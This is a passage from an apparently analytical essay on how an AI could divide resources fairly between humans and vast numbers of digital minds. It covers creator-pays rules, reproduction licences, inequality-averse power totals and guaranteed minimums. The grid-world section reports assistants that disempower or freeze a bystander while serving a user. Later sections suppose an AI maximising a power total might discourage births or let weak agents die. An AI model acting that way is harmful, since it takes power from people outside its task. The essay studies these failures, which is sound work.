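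But lineage shares are hard to reconcile with ontogeny non-discrimination. Two identical minds could hold very different amounts because one had a more prolific ancestor. This isn't strictly a contradiction, because the principle concerns moral status, and Bostrom and Shulman accept that there may be overriding practical reasons for unequal legal treatment. Their example is limiting the political power of copies that came from illegal mass replication. A lineage rule would go further by also reducing the shares of legally created copies.

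The rule also has a large loophole. A firm could design new minds from scratch instead of copying old ones, and each would found a new lineage with a full share. If the AI set a threshold for how similar two minds must be to count as related, designers would make new minds just different enough to avoid it. It seems better to assign minds to lineages by who caused them to exist than by how similar they are.

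### Making creators pay

Under this rule, whoever creates an agent must provide for it from their own share. Philosophers have debated a version of this idea for human children. *Children as public goods* says that having children creates "costly entitlements" that parents or society must meet.

*Should Kids Pay Their Own Way?* (Tomlin 2015) describes the two usual positions on who should bear the costs of children. Suppose Fred and Wilma live next to a childless couple, and each household starts with a fair share. Fred and Wilma then have a daughter. According to Parents Pay, a view Tomlin finds in Eric Rakowski, Hillel Steiner and others, Fred and Wilma must bear the costs because they created them. They couldn't expect the neighbours to help feed a pet, and on this view the costs of a child are similar. According to Society Pays, the neighbours should contribute because they will benefit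 from a next generation.

Society Pays relies on a principle of fair play, that people shouldn't gain from others' work without doing their part. But the next generation may not benefit everyone. Robert Nozick also objected to fair play in general, arguing that people can't usually hand out benefits nobody requested and then demand payment. Paula Casal and Andrew Williams also reject the usual argument for Society Pays. They think justice needn't require a subsidy for parents whose children benefit others, though it may require a tax on parents whose children burden others.

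Tomlin adds a third option, Kids Pay, in which children contribute once they are adults because they benefited from their upbringing. He thinks this would probably work best combined with Parents Pay. Kids Pay is less convincing for digital minds. Tomlin's argument depends partly on the fact that a child needs certain goods before she can accept or refuse them, but a copied digital mind may be a competent adult from the start. Charging it for its own creation could also leave it in permanent debt if wages have fallen to the level of its running costs.

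Society Pays might be reasonable for the first digital minds, whose work could make everyone richer. But the last of 10^22 minds is unlikely to benefit others as much as its share takes from them. In a race between copiers, they create minds precisely because those minds take shares from others. The case for making creators pay is therefore stronger for digital minds than for human children.

Vallentyne (2002), in *Equality and the Duties of Procreators*, assumes that everyone has a limited duty to promote equal life prospects, including those of children. But when a new child changes what equality requires, procreators must ensure that other people aren't disadvantaged, and they owe this to them. Under a rule built on these duties, a newcomer keeps its claim to help, and its creator has to compensate anyone who would otherwise lose. The duty to compensate falls on those who voluntarily bring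 the new being into existence, so someone cloned against their will owes nothing. For digital minds, those who owe compensation might include the developer and whoever starts a particular copy.

This rule does well on the test of creation incentives. If a creator with share s must give half of it to a new mind, the two hold s between them and everyone else keeps what they had. The rule also limits the damage from miscounting. If a manufacturer produced a trillion thermostats that the AI mistook for agents, their shares would come out of the manufacturer's own, and everyone else's would be unaffected.

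The rule has to specify how much creators must provide for each newcomer. If they only have to provide enough to keep it running, a digital mind with 5 billion units could create trillions of minds that have almost nothing to spare. If they must provide a full equal share, nobody who holds only one share could create anyone, including a human child. An amount in between seems best, but any fixed amount would leave some newcomers much poorer than others through no choice of their own. If an AI then equalised all holdings, everyone would again have to provide for the newcomers, which would restore the incentive to copy.

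The most serious objection to making creators pay may be that other people share the benefits. In *Egalitarian Justice, Population Size and Parents' Responsibility for the Costs of Children*, Olsaretti rejects as indefensible a view that treats having children much like other costly lifestyle choices. She also notes that universal pensions spread the benefits of children across society, so fairness to parents may require spreading the costs too. Similarly, if humans come to live on taxes from the work of digital minds, they can't easily claim to have no responsibility for the costs of those minds.

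If a creator can't pay for a mind's upkeep, either someone else supports the mind or it goes without. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that prospective parents could post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs before creating them. If the mind might run indefinitely, the bond's returns would have to cover its costs. At a real return of 2% a year, a mind that costs 0.001 units a year would need a bond of 0.05 units. This is easily affordable in the example, but bonds can fail, and somebody would have to bear that risk.

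### Licences to reproduce

Another repair keeps equal shares but limits the number of agents. Shulman and Bostrom mention permits that an authority would allocate by quota. Campbell, Kolk and Mosquera (2022) consider human reproduction in *Universal procreation rights and future generations*. Childbearing above replacement level is eventually unsustainable, and they argue that this supports two limits on a universal right to procreate. The first is compossibility, which roughly means that everyone must be able to exercise the right together. The second is equality between people's opportunities to procreate.

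Both limits are much tighter for digital minds. Humans can replace those who die without increasing their population, but any reproduction among minds that never die makes the population grow. If the authority lets the population grow only as fast as the economy, each agent's holding stays constant in absolute terms. Humans' share of the total could still shrink if digital minds used most of the licences. An equal quota for each agent would reduce this problem, but only if humans used their licences or could sell them. If they sold them, they would at least be paid for accepting a smaller share.

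Licences restrict digital minds more than they restrict humans, since a mind that could copy itself within hours gives up much more than a couple who want two children. Licences also require close supervision. Bostrom and Shulman think society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can run digital minds, including private computers. They suggest a digital inspector could search a computer, report any crime, and then erase its memory of everything else. Supervision would still have to be extremely reliable, because one hidden mind that doubled every hour would become more than a million minds in twenty hours.

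The authority would then have to decide how much to give unlicensed minds. If they receive full shares, their creators gain by breaking the rule. If they receive nothing, the AI leaves innocent minds without resources because of what their creators did. The least bad option may be to support them at their creators' expense, as under the previous rule. This works only if the creators have something left to take, so it would deter a wealthy firm much more than a mind that had already given everything it owned to its copies.

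## Adding up everyone's power with extra weight for the weak

An AI could choose whatever most increases everyone's total power, regardless of how resources are split. The simplest total is a plain sum of bits, but this would let many weak digital minds outweigh a powerful human. An inequality-averse total, which gives more weight to gains for agents with little power, might help.

### What a plain sum did in small grid worlds

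The grid-world experiments of Yang and colleagues give a little evidence about plain sums. In these experiments, an assistant served a user and often disempowered a bystander. The table shows the percentage of layouts in which the bystander lost power when the assistant's objective left the bystander out.

| What the assistant could do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
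|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from outside the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differed significantly only in the last two rows. More capable assistants didn't always do more harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant able to move any box has more ways to help the user, so it gets in the bystander's way less often. Their tentative explanation for the gap in the last row is that the empowerment calculation already assumed the bystander would move at random, while the goal-inferring assistant seems to have treated those movements as noise and frozen the bystander to remove it.

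An assistant trained on the plain sum of both agents' empowerment often gave the bystander more power but left the user worse off. The bystander also reached its goals more often. Including the bystander in the sum therefore helps it, but the assistant can still take power from one agent whenever another gains more. Yang and colleagues didn't test a sum that favours the weaker agent. They also doubt that a joint objective would scale easily to many bystanders, because the assistant would have to know what actions each of them can take.

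These percentages are not estimates of how often assistants would harm bystanders elsewhere. The program that generated the layouts always started the user somewhere that boxes could trap it. The single bystander followed a fixed route planner and never adapted, and the empowerment estimate looked only three steps ahead. The baseline assistant acted at random and could free a trapped bystander by accident, so some of the measured loss came from failing to help rather than from interfering.

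### From reachable goals to a total

Heitzig and Potham propose a total with inequality aversion built in. They first measure each person's power. For every goal the person might have, the AI estimates the probability that the person would attain it, discounted for delay, given a model of how people actually behave. If C is this discounted probability for one goal, the person's power is

I = log2 Σ C^ζ,

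where the sum runs over all possible goals, and ζ is a number above 1 that rewards reliability. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2. A person who can attain any one of k goals for certain has log2 k bits, as with the older empowerment measure. Now suppose someone chooses between two coin tosses, and the four possible results are all different. Each result is attainable with probability one half, the four squares add up to 1, and the person has 0 bits. Someone choosing between two certain outcomes has 1 bit.

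The AI then combines everyone's power into

P = −log2 Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum now runs over people, and ξ, which must be positive, sets the degree of inequality aversion. Each person adds a term to the sum that shrinks as they gain power, and the minus sign in front means that a smaller sum gives a higher total. Take three people with 1, 3 and 10 bits, and let ξ be 1. The total is 0.68 bits. Giving the strongest person ten more bits leaves it at 0.68, while giving the weakest person one more bit raises it to 1.41.

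An advantage of this total over totals of well-being is that a digital mind gets no extra weight for wanting its goals more intensely or enjoying them more, since C can't exceed 1. Enough digital minds together can still outweigh a human.

### Why the formula has this shape

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms, which are conditions they think a total should satisfy. The total should depend only on how much power each person has, not on who they are. It should have no sudden jumps, and it should rise whenever someone gains power and nobody loses any. People who have the same power in two situations shouldn't affect which is better. Adding an all-powerful person should leave the total unchanged, a condition they call disempowerment focus. Together, these conditions imply that the total is built from a separate term for each person.

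Another axiom concerns delay. If everyone's goals became harder to attain by the same factor, everyone would lose the same number of bits, and the ranking of situations shouldn't change. That leaves three possible shapes for each person's term. It could grow exponentially with their bits, which would reward concentrating power in one person, it could be proportional to their bits, which gives the plain sum, or it could be the negative exponential in the formula above.

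Heitzig and Potham derive the negative exponential by adding either of two axioms. One is the Pigou–Dalton principle from welfare economics, under which moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total, provided the stronger person doesn't end up the weaker of the two. The other is that some losses to one person are so large that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for them. The logarithm outside the sum comes from a final condition on how one person's power adds up across unrelated situations.

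Disempowerment focus also helps with the awkward question of whether an AI that empowers every agent should count itself. Heitzig and Potham count only humans. But if an AI that served every agent, including itself, were already far stronger than the rest, its own term in the sum would be almost zero. It would gain almost nothing by making itself stronger for its own sake, though it might still seek power to help others.

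### How many others can outweigh one person

Suppose one person and k others have 1 bit each, roughly a single choice between two options. The AI could take away that person's last bit and give the k others as much power as it liked. Before the change, the sum inside the formula is (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ). Afterwards the person with 0 bits contributes 1, and the others contribute something above zero however strong they become, so the sum is more than 1. If (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ) is no more than 1, the change must therefore make things worse. This holds when

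k ≤ 2^ξ − 1.

Heitzig and Potham prove this as a corollary of their axioms. They leave ξ open, but an earlier version of their work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), set ξ to 1 so that no gain to any one other person could justify taking away someone's last binary choice. It also tested the approach in a grid world, where a robot learned in all five training runs to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of the way. The test included only one human, so it gives no evidence about trade-offs between people.

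With ξ = 1, the protection ends when two others stand to gain, because together they can outweigh the loss if each rises from 1 bit to more than 2 bits. Three others can outweigh it by rising from 1 bit to 2, since the sum then falls from 2 to 1.75. The AI would thus leave one person with no choice so that three people could have four options instead of two.

Heitzig and Potham concede that their aversion to inequality may look extreme. But ξ = 1 gives very little protection against the number of digital minds that could exist. To protect one agent's last bit from 10^16 others who also have 1 bit, ξ must be about 53, and for 10^22 others it must be about 73. Each tenfold increase in population adds only about 3.3 to the required value, so raising ξ enough may look easy.

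But a high ξ can require large sacrifices for small gains. Suppose ξ is 53.2, one agent has 0 bits of power, and 10^16 others have 1 bit each. Raising the weakest agent's power by a tenth of a bit then improves the sum slightly more than giving all the others unlimited power would. If that agent is very hard to help, the AI might devote almost all its resources to a tiny improvement, which would be difficult to justify to the others.

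The figure of 53 applies when the others are as weak as the person who loses out. If they are already strong, much less inequality aversion is enough. With ξ = 2, no gain to 10^16 agents who start with 32 bits each could outweigh one human's fall from 1 bit to 0.

On the other hand, humans who are better off than newcomers get no such protection, however large ξ is. An inequality-averse total protects whoever is weakest, and in a rich world the weakest may not be humans. If a human has 2 bits and a digital mind has 1, the AI can improve the total by reducing the human to 1 bit and raising the digital mind above 2. This is true of any total that ignores who is who and counts every gain as an improvement.

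### What new agents do to the total

Heitzig and Potham give their AI a fixed set of humans, so they don't discuss what happens as the population grows. The calculations from here on extend their formula to cases that the paper leaves out. If N agents all have power I, the formula becomes

P = ξI − log2 N.

Any new agent with finite power lowers the total, P, because it adds a positive term to the sum inside the formula. Doubling the population lowers P by one bit unless everyone gains 1/ξ bits of power. If power grows with the logarithm of an agent's resources and ξ is 1, each agent would need twice the resources to offset the doubling. With twice as many agents, total resources would have to quadruple.

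This gives the AI a reason to avoid dilution by stopping new agents from coming into existence. Humans may welcome that when a firm plans to create a trillion minds, but the same reason applies to human children. An AI that maximised this total might discourage people from having children even if the children would have excellent lives.

The formula could also give the AI a reason to let weak agents die. Suppose two agents have 1 bit and 10 bits, and ξ is 1. The total is about 1 bit. If the weaker agent dies and the AI stops counting it, the total rises to 10. A fixed set of agents avoids this, because someone who dies stays in the sum with little or no power. An AI with a growing population could similarly keep counting everyone who has existed since it started. But it would then have to treat merging as a kind of death. If a thousand digital minds wanted to become one, the AI would count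 999 of them as falling to zero power, and it would probably try to prevent the merger.

Dividing the inner sum by the number of agents would instead turn it into an average. Equally powerful agents would then have a total of ξI, however many there were, so the AI would have no reason to oppose new agents as such. But it could offset a weak agent's effect on the total by creating strong ones. If one human has 0 bits and a million other agents are extremely powerful, the averaged total is about 20 bits, and it keeps rising as the AI adds more powerful agents. Averaging also violates disempowerment focus, since adding an all-powerful agent would raise the total.

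### How an AI would divide resources

The formula ranks outcomes, so it implies a division of resources only once we know how resources produce power. Suppose an agent's power is log2(r/n), where r is what it has and n is what it needs to live. An agent with exactly what it needs has 0 bits, and each doubling adds one bit. The AI then minimises the sum of (n/r)^ξ over all agents. It does best when moving a little from one agent to another would no longer help, which happens when each agent's resources are proportional to

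n^(ξ/(ξ + 1)).

In the invented example with 10^22 digital minds, the budget is 10^20 units, each of the 10^10 humans needs one unit, and each digital mind needs 0.001 units. The table below gives the results for different values of ξ.

| ξ | Human's resources compared with a digital mind's | Units for each human |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 (plain sum) | 1 times | 0.01 |
| 1 | 32 times | 0.32 |
| 2 | 100 times | 1.0 |
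| 3 | 178 times | 1.8 |
| 53 | 880 times | 8.8 |
| Without limit | 1,000 times | 10 |

Each digital mind has about 0.01 units in every row, which is ten times what it needs. With ξ = 1, a human gets 32 times as much as under equal shares, but only a third of what they need. With ξ = 2, a human gets almost exactly enough. Helping humans takes very little from the digital minds here because there are so few humans. Even at 10 units each, humans use one billionth of the budget.

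These results depend heavily on how resources turn into power. Heitzig and Potham think power might rise linearly with money if people can pay others to make independent choices for them. Suppose each agent gains one bit for every n units it has. A human would then get only 0.03 units with ξ = 1, but about 5 units with ξ = 2. An AI unsure of the relationship would need a large margin to choose ξ safely.

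A larger ξ also only postpones the shortage. In the logarithmic case, equal division leaves humans short once there are more than 10^20 digital minds. This threshold rises to about 3 × 10^21 with ξ = 1, 10^22 with ξ = 2, and 10^23 with unlimited inequality aversion. With 10^23 digital minds, their own needs would use up the whole budget, and an AI that ignores agents' identities has no reason to put humans first.

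Inequality aversion reduces one incentive to make copies. Suppose a group with a small part of the budget splits one mind into a million smaller minds, each needing a millionth as much. Under equal shares, the group would get a million times as much as before. Under this formula, it would get a thousand times as much with ξ = 1, and only about 1.3 times as much with ξ = 53.

But a higher ξ strengthens the incentive to need more. A mind that needs 100 times as much as another gets 10 times as much with ξ = 1 and about 92 times as much with ξ = 53. Designers could therefore profit from building inefficient minds. An owner could also keep minds weak by taking whatever the AI gave them, so that the AI kept giving them more. The AI would have to consider why an agent is weak as well as how weak it is.

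Mistakes about who counts as an agent are another problem. With ξ = 1, a small gain for an agent with 1 bit counts about two billion times as much as the same gain for an agent with 32 bits. If the AI mistook simple controllers with two settings for agents, it might work very hard to give them more settings. Controllers that it couldn't improve would do no harm, because they would add the same amount to the sum whatever the AI did. But a wide target probably includes many simple agents that the AI could improve, and inequality aversion makes errors about them more harmful.

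### Giving priority to groups

Humans might do better if the AI favoured weak groups instead of weak individuals. *Group prioritarianism* (Hong, 2024) proposes such a rule for well-being. Hong wants to address the possibility that digital minds would turn resources into well-being much more efficiently than humans do. Suppose the resources for one happy human could support ten digital minds, each with a hundred times that human's well-being. If replacing one human with those ten minds makes the world better, then so does replacing the next, and the best world contains no humans.

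Hong argues that each replacement is acceptable under most theories on which only well-being matters. These include ordinary prioritarianism, which adds up everyone's well-being but gives less weight to gains for those already well off. The extra weight for the worse off doesn't prevent the human from being replaced, because each new happy mind adds to the total.

In Heitzig and Potham's formula, each new agent subtracts from the total, but this may not save the human from being replaced by the ten minds. If each mind could attain a hundred times as many goals as the human, then at ξ = 1 the ten together would subtract a tenth as much as the human does. Replacing the human would raise the total if the human dropped out of the sum after death, but lower it if the human had more than 0 bits to begin with and the AI kept counting them at 0 bits.

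Hong instead adds up well-being within each group, applies a function with diminishing returns to each group's total, and then adds the results. With humans and digital minds as the two groups, the value of a world is

g(human well-being) + g(digital well-being),

where g rises more and more slowly. One motivation is an imagined choice between a nature reserve that gives 100 polar bears 5 units of well-being each and a shopping mall that gives 1,000 humans one extra unit each but wipes out the bears. The mall produces twice as much well-being, yet many people would prefer the reserve. Hong thinks we can explain this by caring about how well the bears do as a group, without giving biodiversity a separate value.

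Suppose digital minds produce 1,000 times as much well-being as humans from each unit of resources. Hong calculates that humans should get about 0.1% of all resources if g is a square root, which is ten million units for each human in the invented example. If g is a logarithm, humans should get about half. Both results depend on the efficiency of digital minds, not their number, so making more copies wouldn't reduce humans' share. In the square-root case, greater efficiency would reduce it, to about a millionth if digital minds were a million times as efficient as humans.

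The choice of g therefore matters a great deal. If we applied Heitzig and Potham's function with ξ = 1 to the two groups' well-being, humans would get about 97% of all resources. Few digital minds would consider that fair when there are a trillion of them for each human. With a square root, digital minds would give up far less and humans would still be very rich in this example, so the square root looks like the better compromise.

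### How to draw the groups

Hong's rule also depends on what counts as a group. It becomes ordinary prioritarianism if every individual is a separate group, and a plain sum of well-being, or something close to it, if everyone belongs to one group. In both cases the human share disappears. Hong suggests that a grouping matters when it helps to explain very large differences in well-being, as the distinction between humans and highly efficient digital minds would. But a grouping can matter without such differences. Humans surrounded by AIs with the same level of well-being could still count as a minority and have a claim to human schools or planets humans can live on.

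Hong doesn't offer a full theory of groups, and thinks our judgements about fair distribution must help settle which groups matter. For example, someone who demands priority as a minority of one is arguing in bad faith. This is reasonable as philosophy, but an AI would need a more definite rule. If g is a logarithm and all groups count equally, each group gets an equal share of resources. Two groups would get half each, but if humans were one group and digital minds formed a million, humans would get about a millionth. There would then be an incentive to create more kinds of minds instead of more individual minds.

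Hong acknowledges that dividing a group can appear to improve the world. If a group's score is the square root of its well-being, one group with 1,000 units scores about 32, while two groups with 500 each together score about 45. Hong responds that we can't compare worlds that contain different groups, so creating a new group makes the world neither better nor worse. Once digital minds exist, we can still say that letting humans die out would be worse, because the human group has existed in either case.

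This response removes any reason to create new groups just to raise the total, but it also removes an objection to creating them. Developers could still create groups for their own benefit, and an AI that followed the rule would then have to provide for those groups. In response to a related worry, Hong argues that we couldn't make every new digital mind a separate group, because society would have to treat each one completely differently. This seems plausible for copies of one mind, but it is less convincing for minds that developers deliberately make different.

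The boundary between groups also brings back the risk of misclassification. In the square-root case, if the AI counted a biological human as a digital mind, that person would get about 0.01 units, a hundredth of what a human needs, instead of ten million.

The rule can also be unfair to individuals. Hong imagines a few very rich royals and an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. The rule could favour adding one more royal over doubling the well-being of everyone else. In a world with 10^22 poor digital minds and a few rich humans, the humans would be the royals. Hong suggests that adding up well-being differently within large groups might avoid this, but is also willing to accept the result, partly because insects outnumber humans and could otherwise claim all human resources.

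On Hong's view, a group that was badly off in the past may deserve more now, even if its present members are as well off as everyone else. Hong considers this an advantage because it can justify reparations. But it could also give humans less priority than new digital minds, since humans would have thousands of years of accumulated well-being and digital minds would have almost none.

Even a generous share for humanity wouldn't protect every human. If an AI adds up well-being within the group, and all humans benefit equally from each unit of that share, it has no reason to prefer an even division to one that leaves some people with nothing. It could use Heitzig and Potham's formula within the group, which would favour the poorest humans. But the formula has no sudden jumps, so it can't give absolute priority to someone who falls just below what they need to live.

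## Guaranteed minimums

An inequality-averse total can give great weight to a starving person, but an AI that maximises it may still let that person starve if enough others gain. A guaranteed minimum, or floor, forbids this. If x_i is what agent i holds and m_i is its minimum, the AI must make sure that

x_i ≥ m_i

for every protected agent before it maximises anything else. With a budget of B, it can do so only if the minimums add up to B or less. If they add up to more, the AI needs another rule to decide who goes short.

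### Resources, power or a fraction of the total

Bostrom and Shulman suggest three minimums for humanity, and think each is plausible but harder to defend than the one before. The first is that everybody should have access to at least a fantastically good life. The second is that everybody should have at least a quadrillionth (10^-15) of the resources in the accessible universe, assuming no aliens have a claim to them. The third is that existing humanity should control a significant fraction of all natural resources and wealth, such as 10%, broadly distributed. If the invented budget of 10^20 units were everything there is, the second minimum would be 100,000 units per person, and the third, at 10%, would be an average of a billion units for each of 10^10 humans.

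The simplest floor is an amount of resources, such as the one unit a human needs to live. An AI can check fairly easily whether someone has it. But a prisoner may have enough food and energy and still have almost no choices.

A floor on power would help the prisoner. The AI could, for example, guarantee each person 10 bits, or about a thousand attainable goals. If power is the logarithm of an agent's resources divided by its needs, each further bit takes twice the resources, so 10 bits would take 1,024 units per human. Giving every human that much would use about a ten-millionth of the budget. But with 10^22 digital minds that need 0.001 units each, the AI couldn't guarantee every agent even 4 bits. A floor may also be unreachable for some people, such as somebody in a permanent coma, whatever resources they get, so it seems better to guarantee the means to power than a measured amount of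 it.

A floor on power also has to apply to each person separately. Heitzig and Potham mention that an AI could pursue another objective as long as their measure of total long-term human power never fell below its starting level. This would not protect each individual. Suppose 10^10 people have 32 bits of power each and ξ, the degree of inequality aversion, is 1. Ignoring time and uncertainty, one person could lose all 32 bits without lowering the total if everyone else gained about 0.8 bits.

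The third kind of floor is a fraction of the total, so it grows with the economy. If a group holds the fraction jointly, some members may still get nothing, which is presumably why Bostrom and Shulman ask for a broad distribution. If each agent holds its own fraction, the AI can't extend the guarantee to an unlimited number of agents, however rich the world becomes. For example, if each agent is guaranteed a quadrillionth of the total, 10^15 agents use up all of it.

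### What floors cost as the population grows

In the invented example, a floor for humans alone takes a very small share of the resources, and that share doesn't depend on the number of digital minds. If the AI provided this floor and divided the rest equally among 10^22 digital minds, each would lose about a ten-billionth of what it would have had without the floor. Floors for every agent take much more.

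| Minimum | Who receives it | Part of the budget used with 10^22 digital minds | Digital minds that use up the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each needs | Humans | 10^-10 | No number |
| A quadrillionth of the total | Humans | 10^-5 | No number |
| What each needs | Every agent | One tenth | About 10^23 |
| One unit | Every agent | 100 times the budget | About 10^20 |
| A quadrillionth of the total | Every agent | 10 million times the budget | About 10^15 |

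The low cost of the human floor also makes it easier to tolerate mistakes. If the AI isn't sure whether someone is human, it can simply include them. Even if it included a thousand false members for every real human, the floor would take only a ten-millionth of the budget. A human wrongly left out would fall back on about 0.01 units, so the AI should clearly err on the side of generosity. (This wouldn't work if designers could produce false members in unlimited numbers.)

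The table also shows that it matters a lot whether the minimum is equal for everyone or varies with need. Shulman and Bostrom worried that an equal basic income would fall below what humans need. They describe the alternative as favouring humans over digital minds with at least equal status and greater need. The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, written for Arb Research, disputes this. Many countries pay disability benefits, and few people consider that unfair to those without disabilities. So if humans need more resources to survive, a government could probably give them more without discriminating.

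This seems right, so a floor for every agent needn't fail at 10^20 minds. But it still fails at about 10^23, and digital minds could reach that number quickly. If they started at 10^10 and doubled every year, they would use up the budget in about 43 years, or about 86 years if the budget also doubled every two years. By contrast, a human population of 10^10 growing 1% a year would take about 2,300 years to use up a fixed budget at one unit each. This supports Bostrom and Shulman's claim that a universal safety net would soon require limits on reproduction.

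A universal minimum may speed up the creation of digital minds. Without one, a firm has no reason to run another mind once that mind's work would be worth less than its upkeep. If everyone else pays for the upkeep, the firm can profit from a mind whose work is worth almost nothing. Setting the minimum low doesn't remove this incentive, because the firm gains even when the minimum only just covers the mind's needs. Making creators pay for the upkeep of the minds they create would remove it, as long as they have the money.

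The resources needed also depend on whether a mind's minimum includes staying alive. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds facing early deletion could have an especially strong claim to resources that would extend their lives, because they would die young when they could have lived long. If each mind had a right to go on running, a firm that kept replacing the mind on one computer would create another permanent claim every time. Storing a paused mind should take far fewer resources than running it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving the states of some early AIs so that they can receive benefits later, and an AI could postpone other digital minds' minimums in the same way, though not those of humans. Postponing helps only if resources eventually grow enough to meet the claims.

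### Accepting a small part to avoid losing everything

Digital minds might accept a floor for humans because it would take so little of their resources. Shulman and Bostrom consider a split that gives humans 0.01% of resources and digital minds the rest. This might be 90% as good for an ordinary human as humans getting everything. Somebody who cares only about total well-being would consider it about 99.99% as good as digital minds getting everything. Shulman and Bostrom therefore think it attractive, before anyone knows how things will turn out, to make the split more likely and both extremes less likely. Their reasons include the risk of moral error, respect for differing moral views, and realpolitik.

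Suppose humans and digital minds face a winner-takes-all contest and agree on the odds. With Shulman and Bostrom's figures, humans do better with the split if their chance of winning is below 90%, and digital minds do better with it if humans' chance is above 0.01%. Both sides should therefore prefer the split over almost the whole range of odds. But if humans have practically no chance of winning, digital minds have little to fear and need another reason to agree.

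The 90% figure is less well supported than the 99.99% figure. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that Shulman and Bostrom don't spell out an argument for the 90%. Presumably they think that further resources do little for someone who is already very rich. But the post notes that Bostrom allowed in an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste*, that future humans might find new, resource-intensive ways to reach very high well-being.

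Humans do less well from the split if power is measured in bits. If humans had the whole invented budget, each would have 10^10 units, or about 33 bits of power. With 0.01% of it, each would have a million units, or about 20 bits, which is 60% as much. Dividing anyone's resources by 10,000 removes about 13 bits, so humans would keep 90% of their power only if they could otherwise have had about 133 bits, or 10^40 units each. The 90% figure is therefore right only if benefits level off much faster than a logarithm, which may be true of comfort and health but is less likely to be true of power. Even at 60%, humans should accept the split unless they think their chance of winning is higher than that.

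Some evidence suggests that people choose a guaranteed minimum when they don't know what their own position will be. The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer ran laboratory experiments in which small groups had to agree on a principle for distributing income before members knew their own incomes. The experiments imitated John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules for society without knowing their place in it. Rawls thought people would make the worst-off position as good as possible. Most of the experimental groups instead chose to maximise average income subject to a guaranteed minimum.

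However, nobody in these experiments could bring in a trillion more participants, and everyone needed roughly the same things. Someone behind the veil who will become one of 10^10 humans or 10^22 digital minds has about a one in a trillion chance of being human. If they do become human, they will starve without a floor for humans. Having that floor would take about a ten-billionth of their resources if they turn out to be digital. That fraction is a hundred times their chance of being human, so the floor is worthwhile only for someone who values not starving at more than a hundred times everything they own. Many people might, but the veil supports a human floor less strongly when humans are so rare and need so many more resources to stay alive.

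### How much a rule can protect those already present

Economists have also measured how much existing agents can lose when others arrive. Thomson (2009), in *Axiomatic theory of bargaining with a variable population*, surveys work on cases where new agents bring no new opportunities, which are the worst cases for existing agents. He claims that holding resources fixed reveals important differences between rules, not that newcomers never bring resources.

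Thomson and Lensberg (1983), in *Guarantee structures for problems of fair division*, studied the guarantees that division rules provide. Harless (2017), in *Wary of the worst*, applies the idea to claims problems, where agents' claims add up to more than there is to divide. Suppose n agents are present and m more arrive. For each original agent, Harless divides what it receives after the arrivals by what it received before. The rule's guarantee for n and m is the lowest such ratio in any problem with those numbers of agents. A guarantee of one third means that no original agent loses more than two thirds of what it had. The rule's guarantee structure is the set of these guarantees for all values of n and m.

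Harless proves that no rule can guarantee an individual more than

1 / (1 + m).

Suppose one agent initially gets the whole budget because nobody else has a claim. Then m newcomers arrive, each also claiming the whole budget. Equal treatment leaves the original agent with 1/(1 + m) of the budget. A rule could favour that agent, but some newcomer would then get less than an equal share. If that newcomer had been there first instead, it would have lost more than under equal treatment.

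Harless also considers the average ratio across the original group. No rule can guarantee an average above n/(n + m), which is about one trillionth for n = 10^10 humans and m = 10^22 digital minds. If the humans started with the whole invented budget, or 10^10 units each, that ratio would leave them with 0.01 units each, the same as under equal shares.

Harless reports that Thomson and Lensberg showed that, in bargaining problems, individuals get the best guarantees from the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each agent the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Thomson showed that groups get the best guarantees from the Nash solution, which maximises the product of everyone's gains. For existing humans, the choice between these solutions matters less than the fact that even the best guarantee shrinks towards zero as m grows.

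There are two ways around this limit. The first is to protect the original agents with a rule based partly on who arrived first, such as one that reserves shares for those already present. The rules Harless studies depend on who the claimants are, what they claim and how much there is to divide, but not on when they arrived. The second is for the AI to guarantee an absolute amount instead of a proportion. Someone with 5 billion units could lose 99.9999% of them and still have 5,000 times what a human needs.

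### Who goes short when the budget runs out

The same theory is useful when an AI has promised every agent enough to live on but can't give them all that much. This is a claims problem in which each agent's claim is what it needs. Harless compares several well-known rules for such problems. *Constrained equal awards* gives every agent the same amount, except that no agent gets more than its claim. *Constrained equal losses* takes the same amount off every claim, except that no agent falls below zero. If there is less than half the total claimed, the *Talmud rule* uses equal awards, capped at half of each claim. If there is more, it uses equal losses but leaves every agent at least half its claim.

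Harless shows that constrained equal awards gives the original agents the best group guarantees. Under two fairly mild conditions, it is the only rule that does. The Talmud rule gives individuals the best guarantees while also making newcomers share in the losses.

But a rule with good guarantees in general may be very bad for humans. The table shows what each human would receive if digital minds became so numerous that the budget covered only 80% or 40% of everyone's needs.

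| Rule | Budget covers 80% of needs | Budget covers 40% of needs |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained equal awards | 0.0008 units | 0.0004 units |
| Talmud rule | 0.9998 units | 0.0004 units |
| Constrained equal losses | 0.9998 units | 0.9994 units |

Each digital mind gets 0.0008 units in the first case and 0.0004 in the second, whichever rule the AI uses, because there are too few humans to noticeably affect its share. Humans keep almost everything if the AI imposes equal losses, but equal awards would leave them with too little to live on, as would cutting every claim by the same percentage.

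It seems reasonable for digital minds to absorb most of a shortage. A digital mind with 80% of its usual hardware could probably keep thinking at about 80% of its usual speed, while a human can't live for long on 80% of the necessary food. Equal losses can still seem unfair to digital minds, since in the first case each of them loses a fifth of what it needs and each human loses a five-thousandth.

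Equal losses protect humans only because humans have the larger needs. Suppose instead that 10^18 newcomers each need 1,000 units and the budget is still 10^20. Equal losses would then take about 900 units off every claim, leaving humans with nothing, while equal awards would give each human the one unit they need. So an AI that doesn't know what future minds will be like can't rely on either rule to protect humans. It could protect them by meeting their guaranteed minimum first, but that would again mean naming a group.

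### Having enough but no say

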